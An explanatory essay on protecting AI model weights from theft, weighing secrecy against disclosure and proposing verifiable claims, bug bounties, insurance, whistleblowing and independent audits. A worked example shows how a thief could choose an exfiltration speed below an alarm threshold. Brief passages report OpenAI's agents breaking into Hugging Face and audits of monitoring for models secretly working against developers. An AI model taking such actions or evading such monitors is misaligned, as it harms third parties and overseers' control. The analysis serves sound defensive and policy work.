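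Theft of weights also differs from most software attacks because the developer can't undo it. Swire argued that openness can strengthen a system over time, since attacks reveal flaws and the owner repairs them. But repairs made after a theft protect only later models. The thief keeps the stolen copy, although it may lose value as better models appear. This makes it riskier to reveal a weakness and trust the company to fix it in time. But it also makes it more valuable to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them, which outside critics can help do.

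Secrecy works better against less capable thieves, who often follow instructions written by others and give up when one step fails, so a missing fact can stop them. It helps less against an insider who already knows the facts. Swire advised anyone facing a determined and well-funded enemy to assume that the enemy knows every flaw the defender knows, and the states in RAND's two highest classes fit that description.

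### A worked example: limits on outbound data

Anthropic did not say how low it set its cap on outgoing data, so the figures here are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

A thief could copy a model with 2 terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the company caps outgoing data at 10 megabits a second, the copy takes about 18.5 days. A reader who learns that a cap exists knows that the company has thought about this kind of theft and may have gained time to notice it. A thief gains little from the same fact, and would discover the cap anyway as soon as the copying slowed down.

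Now add an alarm that sounds when a machine sends more than 2 megabits a second on average over an hour. A thief inside the network has to choose a speed:

| Speed of copying | Time to take 2 terabytes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | Alarm within the first hour, with at most 0.2% of the weights gone |
| 1.9 megabits a second | 97 days | No alarm |
| 0.2 megabits a second | About two and a half years | No alarm |

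A thief who knows the threshold picks the middle row. Without that knowledge, the thief might copy too fast and set off the alarm, or copy so slowly that the company replaces the model first. The threshold is like Swire's hidden camera because a thief can't measure it without risking setting off the alarm.

Knowing the threshold would also help a reader judge the security, since a stricter threshold is better. But the company could share most of this information without the exact number, for instance by stating that making an undetected copy would take more than a month.

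Secrecy matters less as the threshold for network traffic gets stricter. At 0.1 megabits a second, even a thief who knew the exact threshold would need about five years to send the weights out. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works, though the company's ordinary traffic has to fit under the threshold too. The case for keeping the threshold secret is therefore strongest while the protection is still weak, which is also when outsiders have most reason to worry about it. A threshold for network traffic also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, however strict it was.

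### Which details deserve protection

The table below applies Swire's two questions to six types of detail. The ratings are judgements, and a particular company's circumstances could change them.

| Type of detail | Value to a reader | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High: a reader can compare the protections with RAND's lists | Low for common protections; high for a full network diagram |
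| Thresholds | Moderate: they show how strict a limit is | High until the company changes them |
| Known gaps | High: their number, seriousness and age show how well the company maintains its defences | Low for the number; very high for the location of an open gap |
| Suppliers | Moderate: they show whose security the company relies on | Low for partners it advertises; high for small firms that few people know about |
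| Staff | Moderate for the size of the security team; almost none for names | Almost none for the size; high for the names of people who can approve access |
| Past incidents | High: they show how the defences worked in practice | Low after repair, unless the account reveals how the company noticed |

In most rows of the table, a general statement is useful to the reader, and adding specifics mainly helps attackers. A developer can justify keeping secret where its alarms are, which gaps are open and who holds the keys. It has a much weaker case for withholding how many gaps there are, how long they stay open, or what went wrong in an incident whose cause it has since fixed.

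*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared software flaws that had become fully public with flaws disclosed in a limited way. The fully public flaws had a higher risk of a first attack, and attacks on them spread faster and reached more of the targets. This is some evidence for keeping a security gap confidential until it is repaired. It is weaker evidence for confidentiality after the repair, because users of popular software install repairs at different times, whereas a developer can finish repairing its own network before it publishes anything.

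The four reasons for confidentiality also differ in what they can justify. A contract shows that the company promised to keep a fact confidential, but not that disclosing it would be dangerous, and the partner could agree to release a harmless fact. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes secrecy that improves security from secrecy that helps a company compete. Trade secrets mainly help a company compete. They are a legitimate reason to keep a design from rivals, but citing them doesn't show that disclosure would help a thief.

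The argument about rapid change partly undermines the argument that publishing details saves a thief work. Swire recommended changing defences often because this makes an attacker's old knowledge useless. If a network changes every few months, a description of last year's version should do little harm, so the company could publish that description after a delay, with a date on it.

### Secrecy that protects only reputation

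Companies have often cited security to hide embarrassing facts. Anderson's chapter describes a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required Microsoft to share technical information with competitors, except where disclosure might harm security. Anderson implied that Microsoft was exploiting this exception by claiming that far more of its systems affected security than anyone had thought. In 2003 Citibank obtained a court order against reporting weaknesses in cash machines that Anderson and two colleagues had revealed as expert witnesses at a trial. The researchers had published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the technical report more than 110,000 times.

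Anderson also found that makers of security products tended to keep quiet about flaws and to fix them only when forced to, for example by television coverage. A fix could contradict an earlier claim of perfect protection, or embarrass a manager who had reassured the board. He thought opinion was moving towards publishing flaws after a fixed period of notice, since companies might otherwise do little. Even that did not always work, and one company spent a nine-month notice period arguing about which department was to blame.

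These examples are more than twenty years old and none involves model weights, but AI developers have similar incentives. Swire expected government agencies and companies with market power to hide more than was good for the public, because they face too little competition. AI developers compete, but customers can't easily compare how well each developer protects its weights, so a company loses few sales by saying little about its security.

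Anthropic's ASL-3 report mentioned exceptions to the company's security controls but did not count them. A list of the exceptions would greatly help a thief. A count, with the age of the oldest, would let readers see whether the problem was shrinking. It would be of almost no use to a thief, since any competent thief would assume that a large company has some exceptions. A high count might encourage more people to try, which gives the company a security reason to withhold it, though a weak one. A high count would also embarrass the company, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led it to leave the count out.

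## The case for publishing claims that outsiders can test

Critics complain that AI developers leave out even facts that would be of little use to a thief, such as which attackers they expect to stop and who has checked their security. These critics rarely ask for network diagrams or alarm settings. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, made this complaint in 2025 in several reviews of the leading developers' promises.

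*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that a developer can defend a model's safety by showing that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that safeguards would keep those abilities from doing harm. Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies said their models lacked such abilities. Between May and August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each conceded that its strongest model might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Their case for safety has since depended on filters that block dangerous answers and on security that keeps extremists away from the weights, because a stolen copy runs without the filters.

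Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence for their filters, but he found that OpenAI had said nothing substantive about security. He considered SL3 the right security level for 2025 models, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them, and he guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. If he was wrong, OpenAI could have corrected him by stating its level.

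Stein-Perlman also found a gap in the companies' reasoning, which he observed they avoid discussing. Extremists could get the weights if a capable state stole them and then sold them, published them or stored them carelessly. A company that can stop extremists but not such a state from breaking in has not ruled this out.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Vague claims also make it harder for developers to trust one another. Strong security slows research, so a company that adopts it alone falls behind. AI Lab Watch argued that no company would reach SL5 without some coordination. But a company cannot easily show how secure it is, so each has reason to suspect that the others are neglecting security.

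The companies' own policies now depend on this missing information. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if it could "rigorously confirm" that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. Once Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a good case for safety, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to match their overall reduction of risk, delaying its own models if necessary. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions apply. Better public claims would help, although companies would probably want more evidence than a rival's own statements.

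AI Lab Watch asked each company to state what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and to admit when it fell short. Anthropic has since done part of this. For models that could replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4, but promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. Readers can see the difference because Anthropic published both its recommendation and its own plan.

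### What five developers have stated

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues searched for public evidence that 16 companies had kept these promises by the end of 2024. For the promise about weights, they looked for a description of the company's security practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

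The average score on weights was 17%, the lowest of the eight promises, and eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two items out of three. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the companies had promised to secure them, not to publish proof. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, and Meta had less to protect because it was publishing the weights of its main models at the time. Still, each of the three items had been published by at least one company, and Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the others could disclose more without weakening their security.

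The table combines that result for Meta with statements from four other developers.

| Developer | Date | Attackers named | Protections or standard named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Opportunistic thieves, in its advice to the industry on models that could help novices make weapons | ASL-3 protections or better |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | None | Encryption, approval by several people, logging; ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits |
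| Google DeepMind | 2025 | None directly | SL2, with up to SL4 recommended for later models |
| xAI | 2025 | Motivated non-state attackers | "Appropriate" standards, without a name |
| Meta | End of 2024 | None | None of the three items that Wang and colleagues sought |

Google DeepMind's claim is the easiest to interpret because RAND has published what SL2 involves. But DeepMind repeatedly describes its planned levels as recommendations, and AI Lab Watch found nothing in its framework that would require the company to meet them. DeepMind recommends SL4 only for AI that can automate nearly all AI research.

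Anthropic has published the most detail. In October 2024 it listed 17 groups of planned controls, including fake model weights as bait for intruders, regular audits of its cloud systems and sweeps of its offices for listening devices. But it called these descriptions non-binding, so an auditor who found a control missing would not have shown that the company had made a false statement.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework says that OpenAI encrypts its model weights, restricts outgoing connections by default and screens its staff, but not which attackers these measures should stop. The scope is also unclear, because the controls are listed as protection for "unreleased" weights. This probably means all weights that the company has not given away, but a reader could take it to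 exclude models already on sale.

OpenAI's earlier promise for its most capable models was even less specific. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. An outsider could hardly show that OpenAI had broken this promise, because the company itself decides what is sufficient.

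The problem became more pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) had noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to that level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun giving such models "enhanced protection and encryption" of their weights and had paused work on Astra that did not meet the stricter rules. Readers can learn from this that protection improved, but not how strong it was before or after the change. Eight days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

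### Two audits of public claims

The difficulty extends beyond security. In *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. Chaudhury scored the claims on six fields and assessed whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the setting in which the developer ran the test.

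In the abstract, Chaudhury describes the claims as about performance, safety and reliability and gives no count for weight security, so the 21% can't be used as an estimate for security claims. The figure also comes from a small sample and a scoring scheme that Chaudhury designed for the purpose and presented as a proof of concept.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, from the same conference, reports somewhat better support for claims in a larger sample, using a different scale. Of 412 claims in model cards (the documents that accompany published models) and evaluation reports, 38% were well supported and 20% had no support. Among safety claims, 26% were well supported and 28% had no support. Neither audit tested whether the claims were true.

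Claims about weight security are probably harder to verify than most of these. A reader with enough computing power can repeat a published test of a model's mathematical ability, but can't repeat a break-in test on the developer's network.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A lack of known break-ins does not prove that a company is secure, because companies do not always announce break-ins. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public did not learn of the intrusion until the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

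According to the newspaper, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives decided against an announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. These reasons are understandable by the usual standards for data breaches, which mainly protect customers, but they matter less to someone judging whether OpenAI can keep its secrets.

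Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 podcast interview that he had written an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important research secrets. He said he sent it to members of the board after a serious security incident and received a formal warning for doing so. He also said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was a major reason.

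OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and told the board about it before he joined. Outsiders can't determine which account of the dismissal is right, but neither side disputes that OpenAI kept the intrusion from the public for more than a year. Anyone who took the lack of news during that time as a sign of good security would have been misled. The episode is not evidence that anyone has stolen OpenAI's weights.

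### A public statement that gives a thief little

A developer could publish much more than these companies do while keeping its sensitive settings private. For example, OpenAI says in its framework that "independent assessments validate effectiveness", but it doesn't say who carried out the assessments, which buildings they covered, or what the controls were effective against. The version below adds those facts, using invented details.

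| Part of the statement | Example | How someone could find it false |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers covered | Criminal groups of up to ten experts with $1 million, and any single employee | A red team reaches the weights within those limits |
| Attackers excluded | State agencies, and employees who conspire with one another | Not applicable: the company makes no promise here |
| Sites covered | Every site that holds the weights of a model on sale, including those of two cloud partners | A partner's employee knows of a site that the checker left out |
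| Standard | RAND's 2026 list of SL3 controls | An auditor finds a listed control missing |
| Checker | Northgate Assurance | The firm denies having done the work |
| Date | Tests ended on 28 August 2026 | The firm's records give another date |
| Exceptions | Four, the oldest open for 70 days | An employee knows of a fifth |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027, or sooner if the company adds a site | The company still cites the statement in March |

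A newspaper reader could check only the date, the expiry and whether the firm exists. But specific claims would let many more people recognise a false statement. If the company said it had four exceptions, an engineer who knew of six could tell that the number was wrong. The same engineer would find nothing definite to contradict in the claim that "independent assessments validate effectiveness".

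The expiry date also makes a failure to publish more informative. If the company has promised a new statement by the end of February and publishes nothing, customers and journalists can ask why. Without a date, a company can keep citing an old assessment long after it has replaced the network that the firm tested.

Most of these facts would help a thief very little. A state agency would already know that SL3 defences are not meant to stop states. The riskiest entry is the list of sites, because naming an unprotected data centre directs thieves to it. The company could avoid this by keeping the weights out of that data centre until the protections are ready. Naming the firm that checks the claims also gives thieves another target, but the company could wait to name it until the firm has finished its work and destroyed its notes.

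The statement would still not prove that the controls can stop a criminal group. The firm might have missed a weakness, or RAND's list might omit a measure that matters. The company's lawyers may also object, because precise statements are easier to use in a lawsuit and, in some places, a false one can bring statutory penalties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite a warning from legal scholars that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from even documenting their models' risks.

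### Paying people to find flaws

A precise statement does little good if the company loses nothing when it is false. A company can put money at stake by offering a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report a flaw. For example, a developer could place a decoy file under the same protections as its model weights and pay anyone who manages to read it. A successful attempt would disprove the claim without exposing a real model.

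An unclaimed prize would be much weaker evidence, partly because the prize may be too small. The criminal syndicates RAND describes spend up to $1 million on an operation. A team that expected to spend this much and gave itself a 20% chance of success would need a $5 million prize to break even. The rules would also have to forbid bribery, extortion and burglary, which a real thief could use, so a bounty tests the software around the weights better than it tests the staff or the buildings.

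Under the terms of some existing bounties, a company could also pay for proof that its claim was false without the public ever hearing of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave studied bounties for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic doesn't let them reveal even flaws it has fixed without its consent. Both companies also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that participants can't see.

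Anthropic already offers some better terms for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, though the company pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them by a published standard and release statistics after a limited period of secrecy. They compare this to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. For weight security, the statistics could include how many testers reached the decoy and how long the company took to fix the weakness.

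### Insurance

An insurer that covers the theft of weights has money at stake, so it has reason to ask the developer detailed questions in private. If the developer lies about a control, the insurer may be able to refuse payment. Suppose a policy pays $500 million and the chance of theft is 1% a year. A lie that voids the policy then costs the developer an average of $5 million a year in lost protection. If the developer would notice only half the thefts, the cost falls to $2.5 million, because it can't claim for a theft it never discovers.

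Insurers would also struggle to set the price, since there is no public record of confirmed thefts. Cyber policies commonly exclude some attacks by states, the attackers that developers are least able to stop. Much of the harm from a stolen model could also fall on people who have no contract with the developer or the insurer, and a policy that covers only the developer's losses gives the insurer little reason to consider that harm. The public would learn something if the developer published the policy's limits and exclusions, but not much if it said only that it was insured.

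### Protected whistleblowing

Employees can often spot a false claim without a special test, because they know which rules their colleagues bypass. They are more likely to report it if they trust the company not to punish them. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient and promises to protect staff who report from retaliation. If a report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also receives a quarterly summary of reports, including those that Anthropic did not substantiate.

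Anthropic has become more open about these arrangements. In its response to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), it said it expected to share more about its whistleblowing policy soon, and it published a policy in March 2026. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements (which bar people from criticising a company) to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. That promise doesn't necessarily free them to reveal confidential details of Anthropic's security.

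Even a well-protected employee needs a specific promise to compare with the facts, and Anthropic's current policy no longer mentions corporate espionage teams. Employees' reports also go to Anthropic first. If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a serious safety risk, it must tell the board but only "may" tell the public.

Good security also reduces the number of possible whistleblowers. A company that follows RAND's advice gives few people access to the weights and divides knowledge of the defences among separate teams. Most employees then can't tell whether the public statement is true, and the company can more easily guess who reported that it was false.

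## The case for confidential audits by independent experts

An independent auditor can read the logs and diagrams that a company withholds from the public, test the company's claims against them, and publish only a conclusion about whether the claims held up. A thief would learn little from that conclusion. Companies have long opened their accounts to outside auditors on similar terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models also open their safety and security records to outside auditors.

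Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI, and employees of leading AI developers. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which developers invite to evaluate their models. Brundage and his co-authors have firsthand knowledge of the subject, but some of them would benefit if demand for audits grew.

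Independent auditors would verify what a company claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk, one of which includes theft of model weights. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can still mislead. For example, if a developer protected its public service well but left the storage that holds the weights exposed, someone who tested only the public service would report good security.

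The US defence department's experience shows why a company's own word may not be enough, even when the standard is precise. From 2015, companies bidding for defence contracts had to state that they met a federal standard for protecting sensitive information, and a later rule gave them until December 2017 to comply. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not meeting the standard. Congress ordered the department to create an assessment scheme, and the department introduced the scheme in 2025, according to a training document from DARPA (2026), its research agency. The scheme is too new to show that outside assessment works better. RAND has also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, to find lessons for AI developers.

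### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor trusts the company. Brundage and colleagues graded them on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from AAL-1, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, to AAL-4, where the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Duration and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Expected to be ready |
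|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–600,000 | January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some access to a model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice, selective reporting, basic failures of security controls | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
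| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden projects | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

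The paper called its cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Its dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

An AAL describes the auditor's confidence, whereas RAND's security levels describe the strength of the defences. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's weights are easy to steal, so readers need both numbers. "SL3 at AAL-2" would mean that a fairly thorough audit found defences fit to stop criminal syndicates, but that a company determined to deceive the auditors might have succeeded.

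Much of the evidence at AAL-1 has little bearing on model theft. Auditors at this level mostly ask the model questions, which shows how it behaves but not who can copy it. They can read the company's security policy but have no good way to find out whether staff follow it. An audit of weight protection probably needs to reach AAL-2 to be very useful. At AAL-3, auditors would directly check every important part of the company's information security.

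Conclusions at every level can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each one to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. If a developer had its weights audited in March and moved them to a new cloud partner in April, the conclusion would lapse until the auditors examined the new site.

### What auditors could check against

Developers already cite two general security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes a system and the controls that protect it, and an accountancy firm checks them against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

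The difference between Type I and Type II SOC 2 audits matters a lot for a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. A Type I auditor might confirm on 1 March that the software requires a second approval. A Type II auditor would look at actual requests between March and August, and could find that engineers spent most of June using an emergency account that bypassed the second approval. If a company says only that it has "a SOC 2 report", readers cannot tell which kind of audit took place.

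ISO 27001 is a standard for managing security. To get certified, a company must show that it identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and corrects failures. The standard lists 93 controls, and the company can leave some out if it explains why. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

Both standards let the company choose which systems to include, so a report might cover the service that customers use but omit the research machines where staff store new models. Neither standard specifies which attackers the controls should stop, or requires measures specific to weights, such as a cap on outgoing data. Brundage and colleagues found that conventional security auditing is mature and some leading developers use it, but that outside assessment of protections for model weights is far less developed. A company could narrow this gap by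 asking its SOC 2 auditor to also test weight-specific controls.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 such controls, adapted from the US government catalogue NIST SP 800-53. They cover 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects a company to need six to twelve months to introduce the controls, so one that began when RAND published the list in late August 2026 would finish between February and August 2027. An auditor who visited earlier could report how many controls were in place, but should expect gaps unless the company already had most of them.

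RAND's list defines what the auditor must check for each control, whereas the phrase "appropriate security" does not. But the list also encourages companies to focus on the controls it includes, so the auditor needs freedom to examine others.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still at version 0.1, is meant for stronger attackers. It aims for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and hardware. An auditor could easily check some of its requirements. For example, the rooms that hold the protected systems must always have two authorised people present and may not contain wireless devices. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or within fifteen if it is locked away.

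Other requirements leave more decisions to the company. For example, the company chooses which commands need two people's approval, with emphasis on those that involve protected models or their encryption keys. An auditor would have to check whether the rule worked and judge whether the company had left out an important command.

The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve each facility. Without an outside auditor, others would have only the company's word that it meets the standard. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft. Their experience should make the rules more practical, but their involvement also means that companies that might be audited helped write the criteria. The authors do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough to stop the most capable states, so even a company with a perfect score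 might lack the protection that SL5 implies.

### An audit of weight protection, step by step

In the invented example, the developer named Northgate Assurance as its checker in a public statement. The developer claims to meet RAND's SL3 list, with four exceptions, at its own sites and those of two cloud partners. To test this claim, Northgate needs a lot of information about the weights but almost never needs access to them.

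| Step | Main evidence | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim | The company's statement and its contracts with cloud partners | Not needed |
| List every copy | Storage records, backup schedules and file fingerprints | Not needed |
| Inspect settings and logs | A read-only view of the systems that control access | Not needed |
| Interview staff | Engineers, administrators, guards and partners' technicians | Not needed |
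| Sample controls | Individual access requests, repair records and site visits | Not needed |
| Attack the system | Permission to attack and a decoy file | Not needed if the testers pursue the decoy |
| Report | The team's findings | Not needed |

Northgate and the company first agree in writing on what the terms of the company's security claim mean. "Weights" should include compressed copies, since storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts a model to a quarter of its size and may leave it nearly as useful. The two sides must also decide whether a cloud partner's technicians count as insiders. Habryka and Anthropic's staff argued about that question only after Anthropic had made its promise. The definitions should be settled before Northgate sees any evidence, so that the company can't narrow the claim after an unfavorable result.

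Developers keep many versions of their models, including unfinished ones, research versions and versions made for particular customers. The company gives Northgate a list of every copy, and Northgate looks for copies missing from it. Because weights are large, it can start by searching storage records for very big files. While an auditor watches, company staff can then calculate each file's fingerprint, a short number derived from its contents. Files with matching fingerprints are almost certainly identical.

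Searching a company's storage for files that match the fingerprint of a model's weights works better for finding forgotten copies than hidden ones. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and someone who wanted to hide a copy could split it into smaller files. The search would also miss a copy that an employee carried out of a data centre on a USB stick, an example given by Brundage and colleagues.

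**Inspecting settings and logs.** To check the two-person rule, Northgate reads the setting that enforces it and compares every recorded access with the record of approvals. Software can make this comparison for millions of entries. An access without a second approval would contradict the claim, unless it falls under one of the four exceptions. Northgate should also compare the logs with a record that the logs' administrators can't edit, such as the cloud partner's record of network traffic, because a thief with enough access would alter the logs.

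**Interviewing staff.** Interviews help auditors learn how people get round the rules. Northgate might ask the engineer who dealt with the last serious breakdown how she reached the machines when nobody else was awake to approve it. If she used an account that isn't among the four exceptions, the auditors can look for it in the logs. Northgate should choose the interviewees itself from a full staff list, since a company could otherwise offer only people who know the official answer.

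FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires assessors to determine whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. A camera over a server room might be in the right place and recording properly, but fail the last test because nobody watches the footage. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) sets out assessment procedures for the standard that US defence contractors must meet, which auditors could use as a model.

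Some checks need human judgement, so the auditors can examine only a sample. Suppose that each request for access includes a written reason. Software can confirm that the engineer typed something, but a person has to find out whether it was true. If a fraction *p* of the reasons are false, a random sample of *n* requests will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 2% of the reasons given for requests are false, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false reason. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 1.5%. Sampling can therefore reveal a careless habit but will probably miss a single theft.

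If each of the 262 controls on RAND's full list takes one auditor half a day, checking them all at the company's own sites would take 131 days of work. Checking half of the controls again at each of the two cloud partners would double that to 262 days, or about ten weeks for a team of five. At $2,000 per auditor per day, this part of the audit would cost about $524,000. These rates are invented, but the totals fit the duration and cost that Brundage and colleagues expect of AAL-2.

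**Attacking the system.** Northgate's testers then try to read a decoy file that has the same protection as the real weights. A realistic test would have to match the budget of the criminal groups that SL3 is meant to stop, which could cost as much as the rest of the audit. Testers can save time by starting with an ordinary employee's laptop and password, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. This tests only the inner defences, and Northgate has to say so in its report. It should also say that its testers did not bribe or threaten anyone.

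### How auditors can handle secret evidence

Northgate's notes would be useful to a thief, so the company will want to control where the auditors read its documents, which auditors can read each document, and what they publish.

The simplest method is for auditors to read the documents at the company's offices, on its machines, and take no copies home. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research accepted these conditions when they examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents in July and August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI's staff accompanied on site. The researchers could see internal code and documents, but only on devices that OpenAI supplied and kept on the premises.

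On-site reading makes it harder to take documents away, but it also slows the auditors down. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an earlier example, the investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Three outside researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If auditors use borrowed devices, the company may also be able to see which files they open. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the company can't observe or influence the tests.

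A second method comes from company mergers, where two rivals may need to compare secrets before they know whether the deal will go through. They give the secrets to a "clean team" of people who take no part in decisions that the information could distort. For an audit of weights, team members would not advise other AI developers during the audit or for some time afterwards. This addresses what CNA reported as one of the companies' main worries, that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals.

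The company can also split the work, so that one auditor examines the network, another the buildings and a third the staff records. A thief who bribed one of them would get only part of the information. But the auditors might then miss weaknesses that arise from a combination of facts. For example, the network specialist could learn that backups go to a second site every night without thinking it important, while the buildings specialist notes a broken alarm there without knowing what the site holds. Somebody has to combine these findings, and Brundage and colleagues give this job to a lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the whole conclusion. Each specialist could send the lead auditor short findings without the diagrams behind them, but the lead auditor would still be an attractive target.

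Finally, different readers can receive different versions of the audit report. Under the proposal, the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text. Other employees could read a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

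Readers need the auditor's statement because they can't tell from a summary what the company removed. METR did something similar for Anthropic when it read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Readers got less from METR's pilot with Redwood at OpenAI. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators had no right to disclose independently what it had removed, though they said publicly that they expected more openness in future.

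### What developers have accepted

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who work inside a company with about the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. US regulators already station inspectors at large banks and nuclear power plants. Brundage and colleagues had suggested the arrangement to keep audits up to date.

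On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It linked these agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies had signed in September.

| Organisation | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff |
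| METR | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and check whether its systems recognise such behaviour | METR chooses its methods for the first task; the scope of the second was still under discussion |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's tests of models after training are sufficient | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

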